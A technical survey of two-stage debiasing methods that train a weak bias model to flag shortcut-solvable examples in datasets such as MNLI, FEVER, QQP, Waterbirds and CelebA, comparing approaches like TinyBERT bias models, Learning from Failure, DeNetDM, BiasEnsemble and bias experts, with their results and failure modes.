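# Two-stage debiasing with a shallow bias-identifying model: how it works, its cost in training compute, and its loss of useful signal

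## Dataset bias and the idea of training in two stages

Two-stage debiasing is a family of methods for training a classifier on data that contain a misleading shortcut. The first stage trains a deliberately weak model, which tends to pick up the shortcut and little else. The second stage trains the model that people will use, and gives less influence to the training examples that the weak model gets right. Most of the published work dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns small image classifiers and text classifiers the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

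The shortcut is easiest to see in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These cases are labeled entailment, contradiction and neutral. For MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To write a contradiction, many of them simply negated something. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis are strong signs of contradiction. They then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not compare them with the premises. It still labeled about 53% of MNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. On SNLI, an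 older dataset from the same kind of crowd work, it got 67%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its inference data is labeled as a contradiction.

### Spurious and valid features

A dataset bias is a correlation between a superficial feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) describe it as a feature for which the distribution of labels given that feature differs substantially between training and test data. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label only because of such a correlation, and valid if it bears on the task itself, as when the hypothesis in natural language inference swaps who did what to whom.

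Dataset bias and useful signal overlap more than the definitions suggest. "Animal" in a hypothesis is a sign of entailment partly because crowd workers often replaced "dog" with a more general word. But a dog is an animal, and a model that learns this has learned some real inference. The problem is that such words appear disproportionately often with one label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the artifacts don't make any particular example wrong.

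Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) define dataset bias formally in *Learning from Failure*. A dataset is biased if some attribute $a_b$, other than the one the model should predict, almost determines the label $y$, meaning that the conditional entropy $H(y \mid a_b)$ is close to 0. An example is bias-aligned if a decision rule based only on $a_b$ labels it correctly, and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. A contradiction containing "never" is bias-aligned, for instance, while an entailment containing "never" is bias-conflicting.

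Text fits this scheme less well than images do, because even the most predictive words are infrequent. A pair without any negation seems to give the rule no basis for a prediction, but trained models appear to treat the absence of negation as evidence. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the test accuracy of an ordinary MNLI model by label and negation. The model correctly classified 94.5% of the contradictions that contain a negation word but only 77.0% of those that don't. Its accuracy was lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word, at 67.9%.

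### Why ordinary training learns the cue

Ordinary training (the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's prediction on input $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$. The sum doesn't depend on whether the model reached a right answer for a good or bad reason, so any rule that works on most examples removes most of the loss.

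McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict a second cue, word overlap. When all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, the label is entailment in 2,158 pairs and non-entailment in 261, so predicting entailment is right about 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model can label those pairs as contradictions using another shortcut and keep the overlap rule. That leaves 128 pairs, in a dataset of several hundred thousand, from which the model can learn that word order matters.

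The small number of exceptions doesn't fully explain the problem, though. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed that large networks fit nearly all their training data, including the exceptions. On three datasets, ordinary models reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even on their worst group, but failed on new examples from the same groups. The loss on the exceptions had fallen almost to zero, presumably because the networks memorised them, and the networks learned no rule from them that worked on new examples.

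A bias seems to harm a network only when it is easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues trained a network to identify handwritten digits in images where colour matched the digit 99% of the time. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network whose training data had no such correlation. When they trained a network to identify the colour instead, the digit became the misleading clue. The correlation was just as strong, yet accuracy was 99.97%.

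The model also learned the biased cue first. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned examples dropped quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose and began to fall only once the model had nearly finished learning the aligned ones. Two-stage methods exploit this gap, because a model that never gets past the early phase learns little besides the cue.

### The test beds

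An ordinary test set contains the same bias as the training set, so accuracy on it (in-distribution accuracy) can't show whether a model relies on the cue. Language researchers mostly use challenge sets, which are separate test sets where following the cue gives wrong answers. Image researchers tend to keep the ordinary test set, divide it into groups by label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

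HANS tests whether a model relies on the overlap cue. McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The cue gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", though the first sentence contains every word of the second. In some templates the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, in others it reuses an unbroken run of them, and in the rest it reuses a complete clause. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, so a model can score 50% by guessing at random or by always answering "entailment". All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI answered "entailment" nearly every time. BERT scored 0% on the pairs that swap subject and object.

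It's therefore better to look at a model's scores on the two halves of HANS separately than at its overall score. HANS also doesn't test the effect of negation words. To study those, Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. Of the 206,175 pairs in their training split, 1,521 are entailments with a negation word.

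FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia and labels each pair by whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or isn't enough to tell. Annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often with a negative phrase. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in training claims, and 87% of those of "refused to", are in claims labelled "refutes". A BERT model given only the claim scored 61.7%, against a majority baseline of 33.3%.

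A set of new pairs, written by hand, removes this cue. One pair joins the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with evidence that agrees. In a second pair, the claim and evidence both say he is American. Swapping the evidence between these pairs produces two refuted pairs. Every claim then appears once with each label, so the claim alone predicts the label no better than chance. The set has 956 pairs, all labelled "supports" or "refutes". Two versions are in circulation, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports on both.

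The task in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Most of the non-duplicates are related questions with different wording. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that of the roughly 1,000 pairs that use exactly the same words, only 20% are not paraphrases, so word overlap predicts the label here too. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within questions to get pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and had five people judge each pair.

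BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on PAWS. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same drop. About 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT barely beat a model that labels every pair a paraphrase. The evaluation set has only 677 pairs, so one percentage point is about seven pairs.

**Waterbirds and CelebA.** Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue because most waterbirds in the training data appear over water. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the cue is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Both datasets are still standard. *Mitigating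 Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses them and adds a copy of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

The table gives the accuracy of models with ordinary training, in per cent, on the usual test data and where the cue misleads.

| Training data | Cue | Harder test | Usual | Harder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Word overlap | HANS, rule-breaking half | 84.5 | 26.7 | Sanh and colleagues |
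| MNLI | Negation word | Worst of six groups | 82.5 | 65.7 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| FEVER | Phrases in the claim | Symmetric set, new pairs | 86.2 | 58.3 | Schuster and colleagues |
| QQP | Word overlap | PAWS | 91.3 | 32.2 | *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* |
| Waterbirds | Background | Worst of four groups | 97.3 | 60.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | Gender | Worst of four groups | 94.8 | 41.1 | Sagawa and colleagues |

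These baselines vary between papers, so a method's gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper. Liu and colleagues got 72.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training, twelve points above Sagawa and colleagues, after choosing their settings to favour that group.

### The two stages

The first stage trains a bias model that is too weak, or trained too briefly, to do much beyond exploiting the cue. The bias model then assigns a probability to the correct label of each training example. A high probability flags the example, because the cue alone may have been enough to solve it. The second stage trains the main model on the same data with a loss that accounts for these probabilities, either by giving flagged examples less weight or by combining the two models' predictions. At test time, the main model is used alone.

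### Known and unknown bias

The 2019 methods need someone to specify the bias. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built each bias model from prior knowledge of the dataset. For questions about images, the model was given only the question type, which is enough to learn that the answer to "What sport" questions in the training data is usually tennis. For MNLI and HANS, it was given features describing which words the two sentences share. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) similarly used a model given only the claim for FEVER. This approach works if the bias is known, but identifying it takes a separate investigation of every new dataset.

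From 2020 on, researchers tried to get the bias model to find the cue on its own. Utama and colleagues briefly train a copy of the main model on a small sample. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a much smaller network, while Liu and colleagues stop training an ordinary model early. Nam and colleagues train both networks side by side, so "two-stage" fits their method only loosely.

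There is decent evidence that such a model identifies real dataset biases. Sanh and colleagues took 1,000 MNLI training examples on which their small network was confident and wrong, and sorted them by hand. In 43% of them, the network had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared five or more words. The network was trained without any information about either cue. They also noticed that gloomy words like "dull" and "boring" often went with a contradiction prediction, a cue they had not set out to check.

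A method designed for unknown biases can still depend on knowledge of the bias when its settings are chosen. Utama and colleagues chose their settings from the training data alone and kept the challenge sets for the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues trained without group labels but needed them on a validation set to choose their settings, so for Waterbirds somebody had to know that backgrounds were the problem. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

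The approach faces two main criticisms. First, training an extra model takes extra compute, though *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) describes the compute added by its own briefly trained model as minimal. Second, flagged examples contain valid features as well as spurious ones, so down-weighting them may discard signal the main model needs. Utama and colleagues concede this risk in the methods they build on.

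## How the first model is made to rely on bias, and when it flags the wrong examples

The ideal bias model gets an example right exactly when the cue alone gives the right answer. Researchers can't train for that directly without knowing the cue, so they handicap the model. They remove part of the input, most of the training data or most of the parameters, or they change the loss so that difficult examples barely count. They hope the handicapped model can still learn the cue but not the task.

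### Taking away part of the input

The oldest method withholds an input that the task requires. A hypothesis-only model, like the one that Gururangan and colleagues trained, never receives the premise, so any accuracy beyond chance must come from the wording of the hypothesis. Even a model as large as BERT can be trained to convergence this way without learning to do the task. The other methods don't guarantee that the first model relies only on bias.

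A bias model that receives only part of the input can only pick up biases in that part. Word overlap is a relation between premise and hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only model cannot detect it. To counter the overlap cue, Clark and colleagues had to give their bias model features about shared words. Utama and colleagues describe all such models as estimating $p(y \mid b(x))$, the probability of label $y$ given features $b(x)$ that a researcher has chosen by hand from the input $x$. The remaining methods give the bias model the whole input and restrict something else.

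### Taking away most of the data

Utama and colleagues start from the observation that large pre-trained models pick up surface patterns very quickly. To observe this, they added an artificial cue to MNLI. They attached a digit representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of the examples: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral. The digit matched the example's true label in a share $m$ of these examples, which they varied from 0.6 to 0.9, and was wrong in the rest. They also made two test sets in which every example had a digit, always right in one set and always wrong in the other.

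BERT reached 100% on the first test set and fell to almost 0% on the second within 10,000 training steps. The effect was stronger when the digit was right more often. The experiment shows the order in which BERT learns things, but it is weaker evidence about MNLI's own cues, because a digit that gives the label is much easier to learn than crowd workers' tendency to write "never".

A bias model can also be made by stopping the main model's training early and using that checkpoint. Liu and colleagues do something close to this in *Just Train Twice*. Utama and colleagues found that a model at this stage makes predictions with too little confidence. After one pass over 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three labels.

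A bias model with low confidence can't separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose there are three labels and each example gets the weight $1 - p$, where $p$ is the bias model's probability for the correct label. If the model predicts the correct label with probability 0.4, the weight is 0.6. If it predicts a wrong label with probability 0.4, the correct label gets about 0.3 and the weight is about 0.7. This difference would have little effect on the main model. A bias model that is 95% sure of every prediction produces weights of 0.05 when it is right and at least 0.95 when it is wrong.

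The first model is meant to be overconfident. For MNLI, it is a copy of the main model trained for three epochs (full passes) on 2,000 random examples, about 0.5% of the dataset. The small sample gives it little chance to learn the task, and the repeated passes make it confident. It then makes predictions for the rest of the training data. Because it has never seen those examples, its confidence in these predictions can't come from having memorised them.

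Utama and colleagues used two criteria to choose the sample size and the number of epochs. The bias model's accuracy on the unseen training examples should be around 60% to 70%, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9. They tried 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five epochs, and chose 500 examples and four epochs for Quora Question Pairs. An advantage of these criteria is that they need no challenge set, but meeting them doesn't show that the model relies on a bias. The 60% to 70% range is in effect a guess about how much of a dataset a model can solve with shortcuts.

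Utama and colleagues tested whether the recipe works consistently on real cues by training ten bias models on MNLI with different samples and different initial weights. They counted a development example as easy if a simple classifier got it right and hard otherwise, using a word-overlap classifier for one split and a hypothesis-only classifier for the other. The bias models scored 61–65% overall. On the overlap split, they got 79–85% of the easy examples right and 56–59% of the hard ones. On the hypothesis-only split, they got 72–77% of the easy examples right and 48–50% of the hard ones.

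These figures are stable, and the gaps suggest that the bias models use both cues, but they don't establish that the models use nothing else. An ordinary model would also do better on the easy examples, and the bias models' 48–59% on the hard ones is well above the 33% expected from random guessing. Some of that difference may come from the other cue, which is still available when one classifier fails, and some from real inference.

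One bias model failed to converge and had an accuracy of 33%, no better than random guessing. Utama and colleagues suggest that biased examples may have been too rare in its sample, and they advise discarding such a model and training another on a new sample. This failure is easy to spot, but a model that converges on the wrong features could have the same accuracy and confidence as a good one.

### Taking away capacity

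Sanh and colleagues limit the bias model's size rather than its training data. They use TinyBERT, a pre-trained language model with two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for their main model, BERT-base. It trains on the same data as the main model, with the same settings. Sanh and colleagues reason that a network this small can count negation words and detect repeated words but can't identify who did what to whom.

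TinyBERT gets 67% on MNLI, against 84% for BERT-base. Its reliance on overlap is clearer on HANS. It scores 99.8% on the half where the overlap rule gives the right answer and 0.4% on the half where the rule gives the wrong one. Ordinary BERT, which also relies heavily on overlap, gets 26.7% on the second half. TinyBERT is therefore a nearly ideal detector of the overlap cue.

Negation and word overlap accounted for 86% of TinyBERT's 1,000 most confident errors when they were sorted by hand, which also suggests that the model relies on surface cues. In one pair, the premise asks what explains the inconsistencies in a book, and the hypothesis says that nothing can explain them. The label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction. In another, the premise says conservatives concede that a safety net may be necessary, and the hypothesis attributes the concession to Democrats. TinyBERT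 predicted entailment, presumably because only one word had changed. Only 3% of the errors were predictions of neutral, the label with no strong cue.

However, the sorting covers only confident errors, while the second stage reduces the influence of examples that the bias model gets confidently right. If TinyBERT makes errors by relying on the negation cue, it surely gets some answers right that way too, but the sorting doesn't show how many of its right answers come from a cue alone.

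Sanh and colleagues also planted a cue by adding a label code to 20,000 MNLI examples. Once the code was right in 90% of the training examples, TinyBERT's accuracy on the evaluation data dropped to 0%. This is consistent with TinyBERT relying on the code, but 0% is odd because they describe the codes in the evaluation data as random, and a random code would be right a third of the time.

### Changing the loss

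Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, restricts neither the network nor the data. It uses two networks of the same kind and trains them side by side. The bias model has a loss that favours whatever it already finds easy, called generalised cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $q$ controls the strength of the effect. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ makes the effect visible (CE stands for ordinary cross-entropy):

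$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{GCE} = p_y^{\,q} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CE}$$

The loss multiplies each example's usual gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ by $p_y^{\,q}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p_y = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its gradient, and one with $p_y = 0.01$ keeps 10%. This weakens the corrections from examples the model gets wrong, which have the most influence in ordinary training, so a rule the model learned early becomes entrenched. Since a network learns harmful cues first, that rule should be the harmful cue.

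The main model trains on the same batches with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight that Nam and colleagues call relative difficulty:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

The bias model is $f_B$ and the main model is $f_D$. If the bias model's loss on an image is 0.1 and the main model's is 0.9, the image's weight is 0.1. If the bias model's loss is 2.7 and the main model's is still 0.9, the weight is 0.75. The weights change throughout training, unlike those from a bias model that is already trained and frozen.

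On coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2%.

Nam and colleagues tested how much the special loss matters by training the bias model with ordinary cross-entropy and keeping everything else the same. With 99% bias-aligned digits, the main model's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with ordinary training (50.3%). On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs where the type of image damage correlates with the object, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary training. The bias model trained with cross-entropy had learned part of the real task along with the cue, which removed nearly all the benefit.

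Learning from Failure did less well in some later tests. Nam and colleagues introduced BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, each of which usually takes place in one setting (climbing on a rock wall, for example), and reported that the method raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* tested the method on a version of BAR with 1% bias-conflicting images, using a pre-trained network, and reported 70.2% accuracy, against 70.6% for ordinary training.

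### Is a weaker model more biased?

The low-data and low-capacity methods both assume that a weaker model relies more on the cue. Sanh and colleagues tested this by replacing TinyBERT with larger bias models, up to 41.4 million parameters, and training a main model against each. As the bias model grew, the main model at first improved on the rule-breaking half of HANS and lost a little on MNLI. With the largest bias model, the main model learned to reject entailment whenever the words overlapped. It scored 97% on the rule-breaking half but 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than random guessing.

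The larger bias model got many more training examples right with high confidence, presumably including many that required some inference. These examples then had little influence on the main model. Most of the examples that still had much influence were ones where the overlap rule fails, so the main model learned the reverse of the rule. In this experiment, a weaker bias model was safer, and a model's size was a reasonable guide to how weak it was.

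In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. When they trained a deep and a shallow image network together, the deep one relied on the spurious feature and the shallow one on the valid feature.

Their explanation concerns rank, roughly the number of independent dimensions a network needs to represent a feature. A colour needs few and the shape of a digit needs many. Deeper layers have fewer effective dimensions to offer, so a feature with a high rank is less likely to survive. They bound the chance that feature $i$, with rank $r_i$, is still present at depth $d$ by

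$$\pi_i(d) = O\!\left(\rho_d \, r_i^{-d}\right)$$

where $\rho_d$ is the effective rank of the network's representation at that depth. If one feature has twice the rank of another, the factor $r_i^{-d}$ is 8 times smaller for it at depth 3 and 32 times smaller at depth 5. The result assumes that all the features predict the label equally well, which is nearly true when colour matches the digit 99% of the time. The proof is shaky: at one step a feature's chance of survival rises with its rank, and in the next lemma it falls.

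The experiments are better evidence. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues add the outputs of the two networks, pass the sum to a shared classifier, and train everything at once:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(\phi_b(x) + \phi_d(x))\big)$$

$\phi_b$ is the deep branch, $\phi_d$ the shallow branch and $f$ the classifier. Once one branch supplies the colour information, the other can reduce the remaining loss only by supplying other information. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each branch with the other switched off, after training on data in which 1% of the images are bias-conflicting.

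| Data | Branch | Bias-conflicting | Bias-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5 layers | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| Coloured digits | 3 layers | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 (20 layers) | 3.0 | 99.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 3 layers | 38.5 | 76.7 |

When both branches had five layers, which one learned the bias became unpredictable. The first branch averaged 44.9% accuracy on bias-conflicting digits, with a standard deviation of 22 points over five runs. The number of parameters mattered much less than depth. The deep branch learned the bias whether it had more parameters than the shallow one, fewer, or about the same number.

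Depth doesn't have a consistent effect, though. Pairing three layers with seven worked better than pairing three with four (87.4% against 72.2% on bias-conflicting digits), but six with eight was worse than six with seven (69.6% against 80.4%). In another test, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could identify the object from a network's internal representation early in training. Accuracy was lowest for the deepest network, ResNet-50 (12.9%), but it was higher for ResNet-32 (24.3%) than for the shallowest, ResNet-8 (18.7%).

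This is mostly consistent with the language results, because the training settings differ. TinyBERT trains alone and can rely entirely on the cue, whereas the branches in *DeNetDM* compete over which one learns it. When Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trained a three-layer and a five-layer network separately on coloured digits, both learned the easier cue, colour, before the digit, although the digit was easier to read from the shallower network.

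The other difference is the difficulty of the task. Three layers are plenty for recognising a digit, so a shallow network can use the valid feature if something pushes it to. Two layers of a very small language model are apparently not enough to keep track of subject and object. This would explain why TinyBERT follows the overlap rule on practically every HANS pair while the much deeper BERT-base sometimes does not, which is the reverse of what depth alone would predict.

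The results suggest that a weaker model does not always rely more on bias. Weakening the model works if it impairs learning of the task more than learning of the cue, which depends on both the task and the cue. Using fewer layers seems to increase reliance on the cue in natural language inference but may reduce it in digit classification. Anyone choosing a bias model for a new task would have to find out which case applies, which requires at least some examples on which the cue fails.

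*DeNetDM* has the same requirement. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned its two branches on a small balanced validation set with bias labels. They then trained a third network, as deep as the application requires, against the frozen deep branch while also teaching it to imitate the shallow one. The method reached 85.2% accuracy on coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting images, compared with 74.0% for Learning from Failure. The researchers warn that it may struggle when a dataset contains many biases at once.

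The method also improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments where the label "toxic" correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. Without much tuning, it reached 68.3%, against 58.6% for ordinary training. So the method can work on text, but accuracy alone doesn't show which branch learned to rely on those mentions.

### How the flags go wrong

**The bias model learns the task.** This happened with the 41-million-parameter language model and, more mildly, with the plain cross-entropy version of Learning from Failure. The bias model then flags examples that it classified correctly by learning the task. The sign of this is above-chance accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, which a developer can't measure without knowing the bias. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because 65% could come from a cue that works on 65% of the data or from a half-learned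 task.

**Mislabelled examples look bias-conflicting.** An annotator might mistakenly mark a pair as neutral when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise and does follow from it. The bias model confidently predicts entailment and gives the recorded label a probability near 0. Under the $1 - p$ rule, the example then gets almost full weight, so the main model learns from an incorrect label.

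Timing doesn't help to tell bias-conflicting examples from mislabelled ones. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of bias-conflicting examples with earlier findings that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. If 1% of a dataset is bias-conflicting and another 1% is mislabelled, a perfect bias model could emphasise the mislabelled examples nearly as much as the bias-conflicting ones.

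Sanh and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the first model may flag mislabelled examples in MNLI. They mapped training examples by how confident a model is in the correct label and how much that confidence varies during training. Earlier work had found that one region of such maps, where the model stays confidently wrong, contains a significant proportion of mislabelled examples. The 10,000 training examples that best fitted the description "certain and incorrect" for TinyBERT fell in that region. Sanh and colleagues regard these examples as the most valuable ones for the main model. That could be true even if many are mislabelled, but nobody checked how many of the 10,000 labels were wrong.

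**Hard examples look bias-conflicting too.** A weak model can misclassify an unusual sentence or a badly lit photograph even when the cue points to the right label. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* uses five briefly trained bias models to find bias-conflicting images in BFFHQ, a dataset of faces where the task is to judge age and the cue is gender. Its figures imply that the models find 76% of the bias-conflicting images but also wrongly flag 8% of the bias-aligned ones.

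If 1% of images are bias-conflicting, a set of 10,000 faces would include 100 of them. The bias models would correctly flag about 76 of these but would also wrongly flag about 770 ordinary faces, which is about ten false alarms for every correct one. The ratio is even worse on a dataset of dogs and cats, where the cue is fur colour. On coloured digits there are practically no false alarms, so synthetic datasets make the bias model look more precise than it is on photographs.

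**The data are not biased, or not biased enough.** In the reversed digit experiment of Nam and colleagues, where the task was to identify colour, the loss fell at almost the same rate on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. A bias model trained on such data can only separate easy examples from hard ones. Nam and colleagues accept that their method needs one piece of human knowledge, which is whether the dataset has a bias of the kind that networks learn first. The selection criteria of Utama and colleagues cannot establish this, because a model can be 65% accurate and very confident on a dataset without shortcuts.

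On BFFHQ, Learning from Failure starts to do harm as the bias gets weaker. With 0.5% bias-conflicting faces, it scored 65.2% on a balanced test set, compared with 55.6% for ordinary training. With 2% it still led, 73.1% to 69.0%, but with 5% it fell behind, 79.8% to 82.9%. A dataset in which 95% of the examples follow the cue is still heavily biased by most standards, so this version of the method may help only within a fairly narrow range of bias levels.

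### Making the bias model more biased

Most proposed fixes address the first of these failures. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* attributes this failure to the bias-conflicting examples in the bias model's training data, which act as noise when the model is learning the cue. For example, a few photographs of frogs on beaches are enough to teach the bias model something about frogs when it should be learning about swamps.

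To isolate the effect, one experiment in the paper removes known bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images from the bias model's training set, leaves the main model's training set unchanged, and measures the main model's percentage accuracy on balanced test data.

| Bias-aligned kept | Bias-conflicting kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
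| 100 | 60 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

Removing 80% of the bias-conflicting images, which is less than 1% of the data, adds 17 to 26 points, even though the bias model is not used at test time. The last two rows show that the bias model also needs plenty of bias-aligned images to learn the cue well, so filtering out too many of them is counterproductive.

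In practice the bias-conflicting images are unknown, so BiasEnsemble has to estimate which they are. It trains five bias models from different random starts for 1,000 steps each, using generalised cross-entropy. It keeps an image in the bias model's training set if at least three of the five give the image's correct label a probability of 0.99 or more. A new bias model trains on the remaining images and then assigns weights to the whole dataset as before.

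The method uses five models because a bias such as gender consists of many visual details. Heat maps highlighted mainly the lips for one model and the hair for another. Using five models instead of one raised the method's accuracy on dogs and cats from 77.0% to 81.5% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 6.6 points to 1.1.

With 1% bias-conflicting images, adding BiasEnsemble to Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.2% on coloured digits, from 69.2% to 75.1% on BFFHQ, from 71.7% to 81.5% on dogs and cats, and from 70.2% to 73.4% on BAR. It also reversed the loss on BFFHQ at 5%, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 85.5%, above ordinary training. These figures are the best test accuracy each run reached during training, which inflates the results for every method. The gains are smaller than the experiment with known labels suggests is possible. The filter missed about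 a quarter of the bias-conflicting images in BFFHQ and half of those in BAR.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, instead blame the bias model's objective. The usual softmax function makes the probabilities of all labels add up to one, so a model that becomes less sure of "neutral" has to become more sure of another label. It can therefore become confident in "entailment" for a pair that has no entailment cue. The overconfidence that Utama and colleagues wanted in a bias model is useful only when the cue is present.

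Jeon and colleagues compared a three-way classifier with classifiers that each make one yes-or-no decision, on MNLI and FEVER. The three-way classifier became confident about biased examples more slowly and started to learn bias-conflicting ones sooner. A bias model should instead learn biased examples quickly and bias-conflicting ones late.

Their remedy is one small classifier per label, which they call a bias expert. For MNLI, one separates contradiction from everything else, another does the same for entailment and a third for neutral. An auxiliary TinyBERT trains first, and its confidence $q_{x,y}$ in the correct label sets the weights. The expert for label $i$ minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

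$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target},i} = -\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} q_{x,y}^{\,\alpha}\, \log \sigma\big(f_b^i(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{non-target},i} = -\frac{1}{|D_i^c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i^c} (1-q_{x,y})^{\alpha}\, \log\big(1-\sigma(f_b^i(x))\big)$$

$D_i$ contains the examples with label $i$ and $D_i^c$ all the others, $f_b^i(x)$ is the expert's raw score, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights affect the loss. In the first loss, contradictions that are easy for TinyBERT, such as those with "never", get more weight. In the second, easy examples of the other labels get less weight, so that the contradiction expert doesn't learn the overlap cue from the entailments. This also gives more weight to entailments containing "never", which weakens the cue the expert is meant to learn.

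The fairest comparison is with Sanh and colleagues' method, which uses bias models of the same size and trains the main model the same way. Jeon and colleagues report the following percentage accuracies, averaged over five runs for their own method.

| Training data and challenge set | Ordinary BERT | Sanh and colleagues | Bias experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI / HANS | 84.5 / 62.4 | 83.3 / 67.9 | 82.7 / 72.6 |
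| FEVER / symmetric set | 85.6 / 63.1 | 84.8 / 65.7 | 85.6 / 68.1 |
| QQP / PAWS | 91.0 / 33.5 | 88.0 / 46.4 | 86.8 / 58.1 |

The experts help on every challenge set, though on MNLI and QQP they lose a little more accuracy on ordinary data. Competition between labels may not explain all of the improvement. The biggest gain is on QQP, which has only two labels. The split there produces two versions of the same yes-or-no question, so it can hardly relieve any competition, and most of the gain probably comes from the weights. On FEVER, Jeon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, and at that value even an example to which TinyBERT gives a probability of 1% keeps a weight of about 0.95, so the gain presumably comes from the split.

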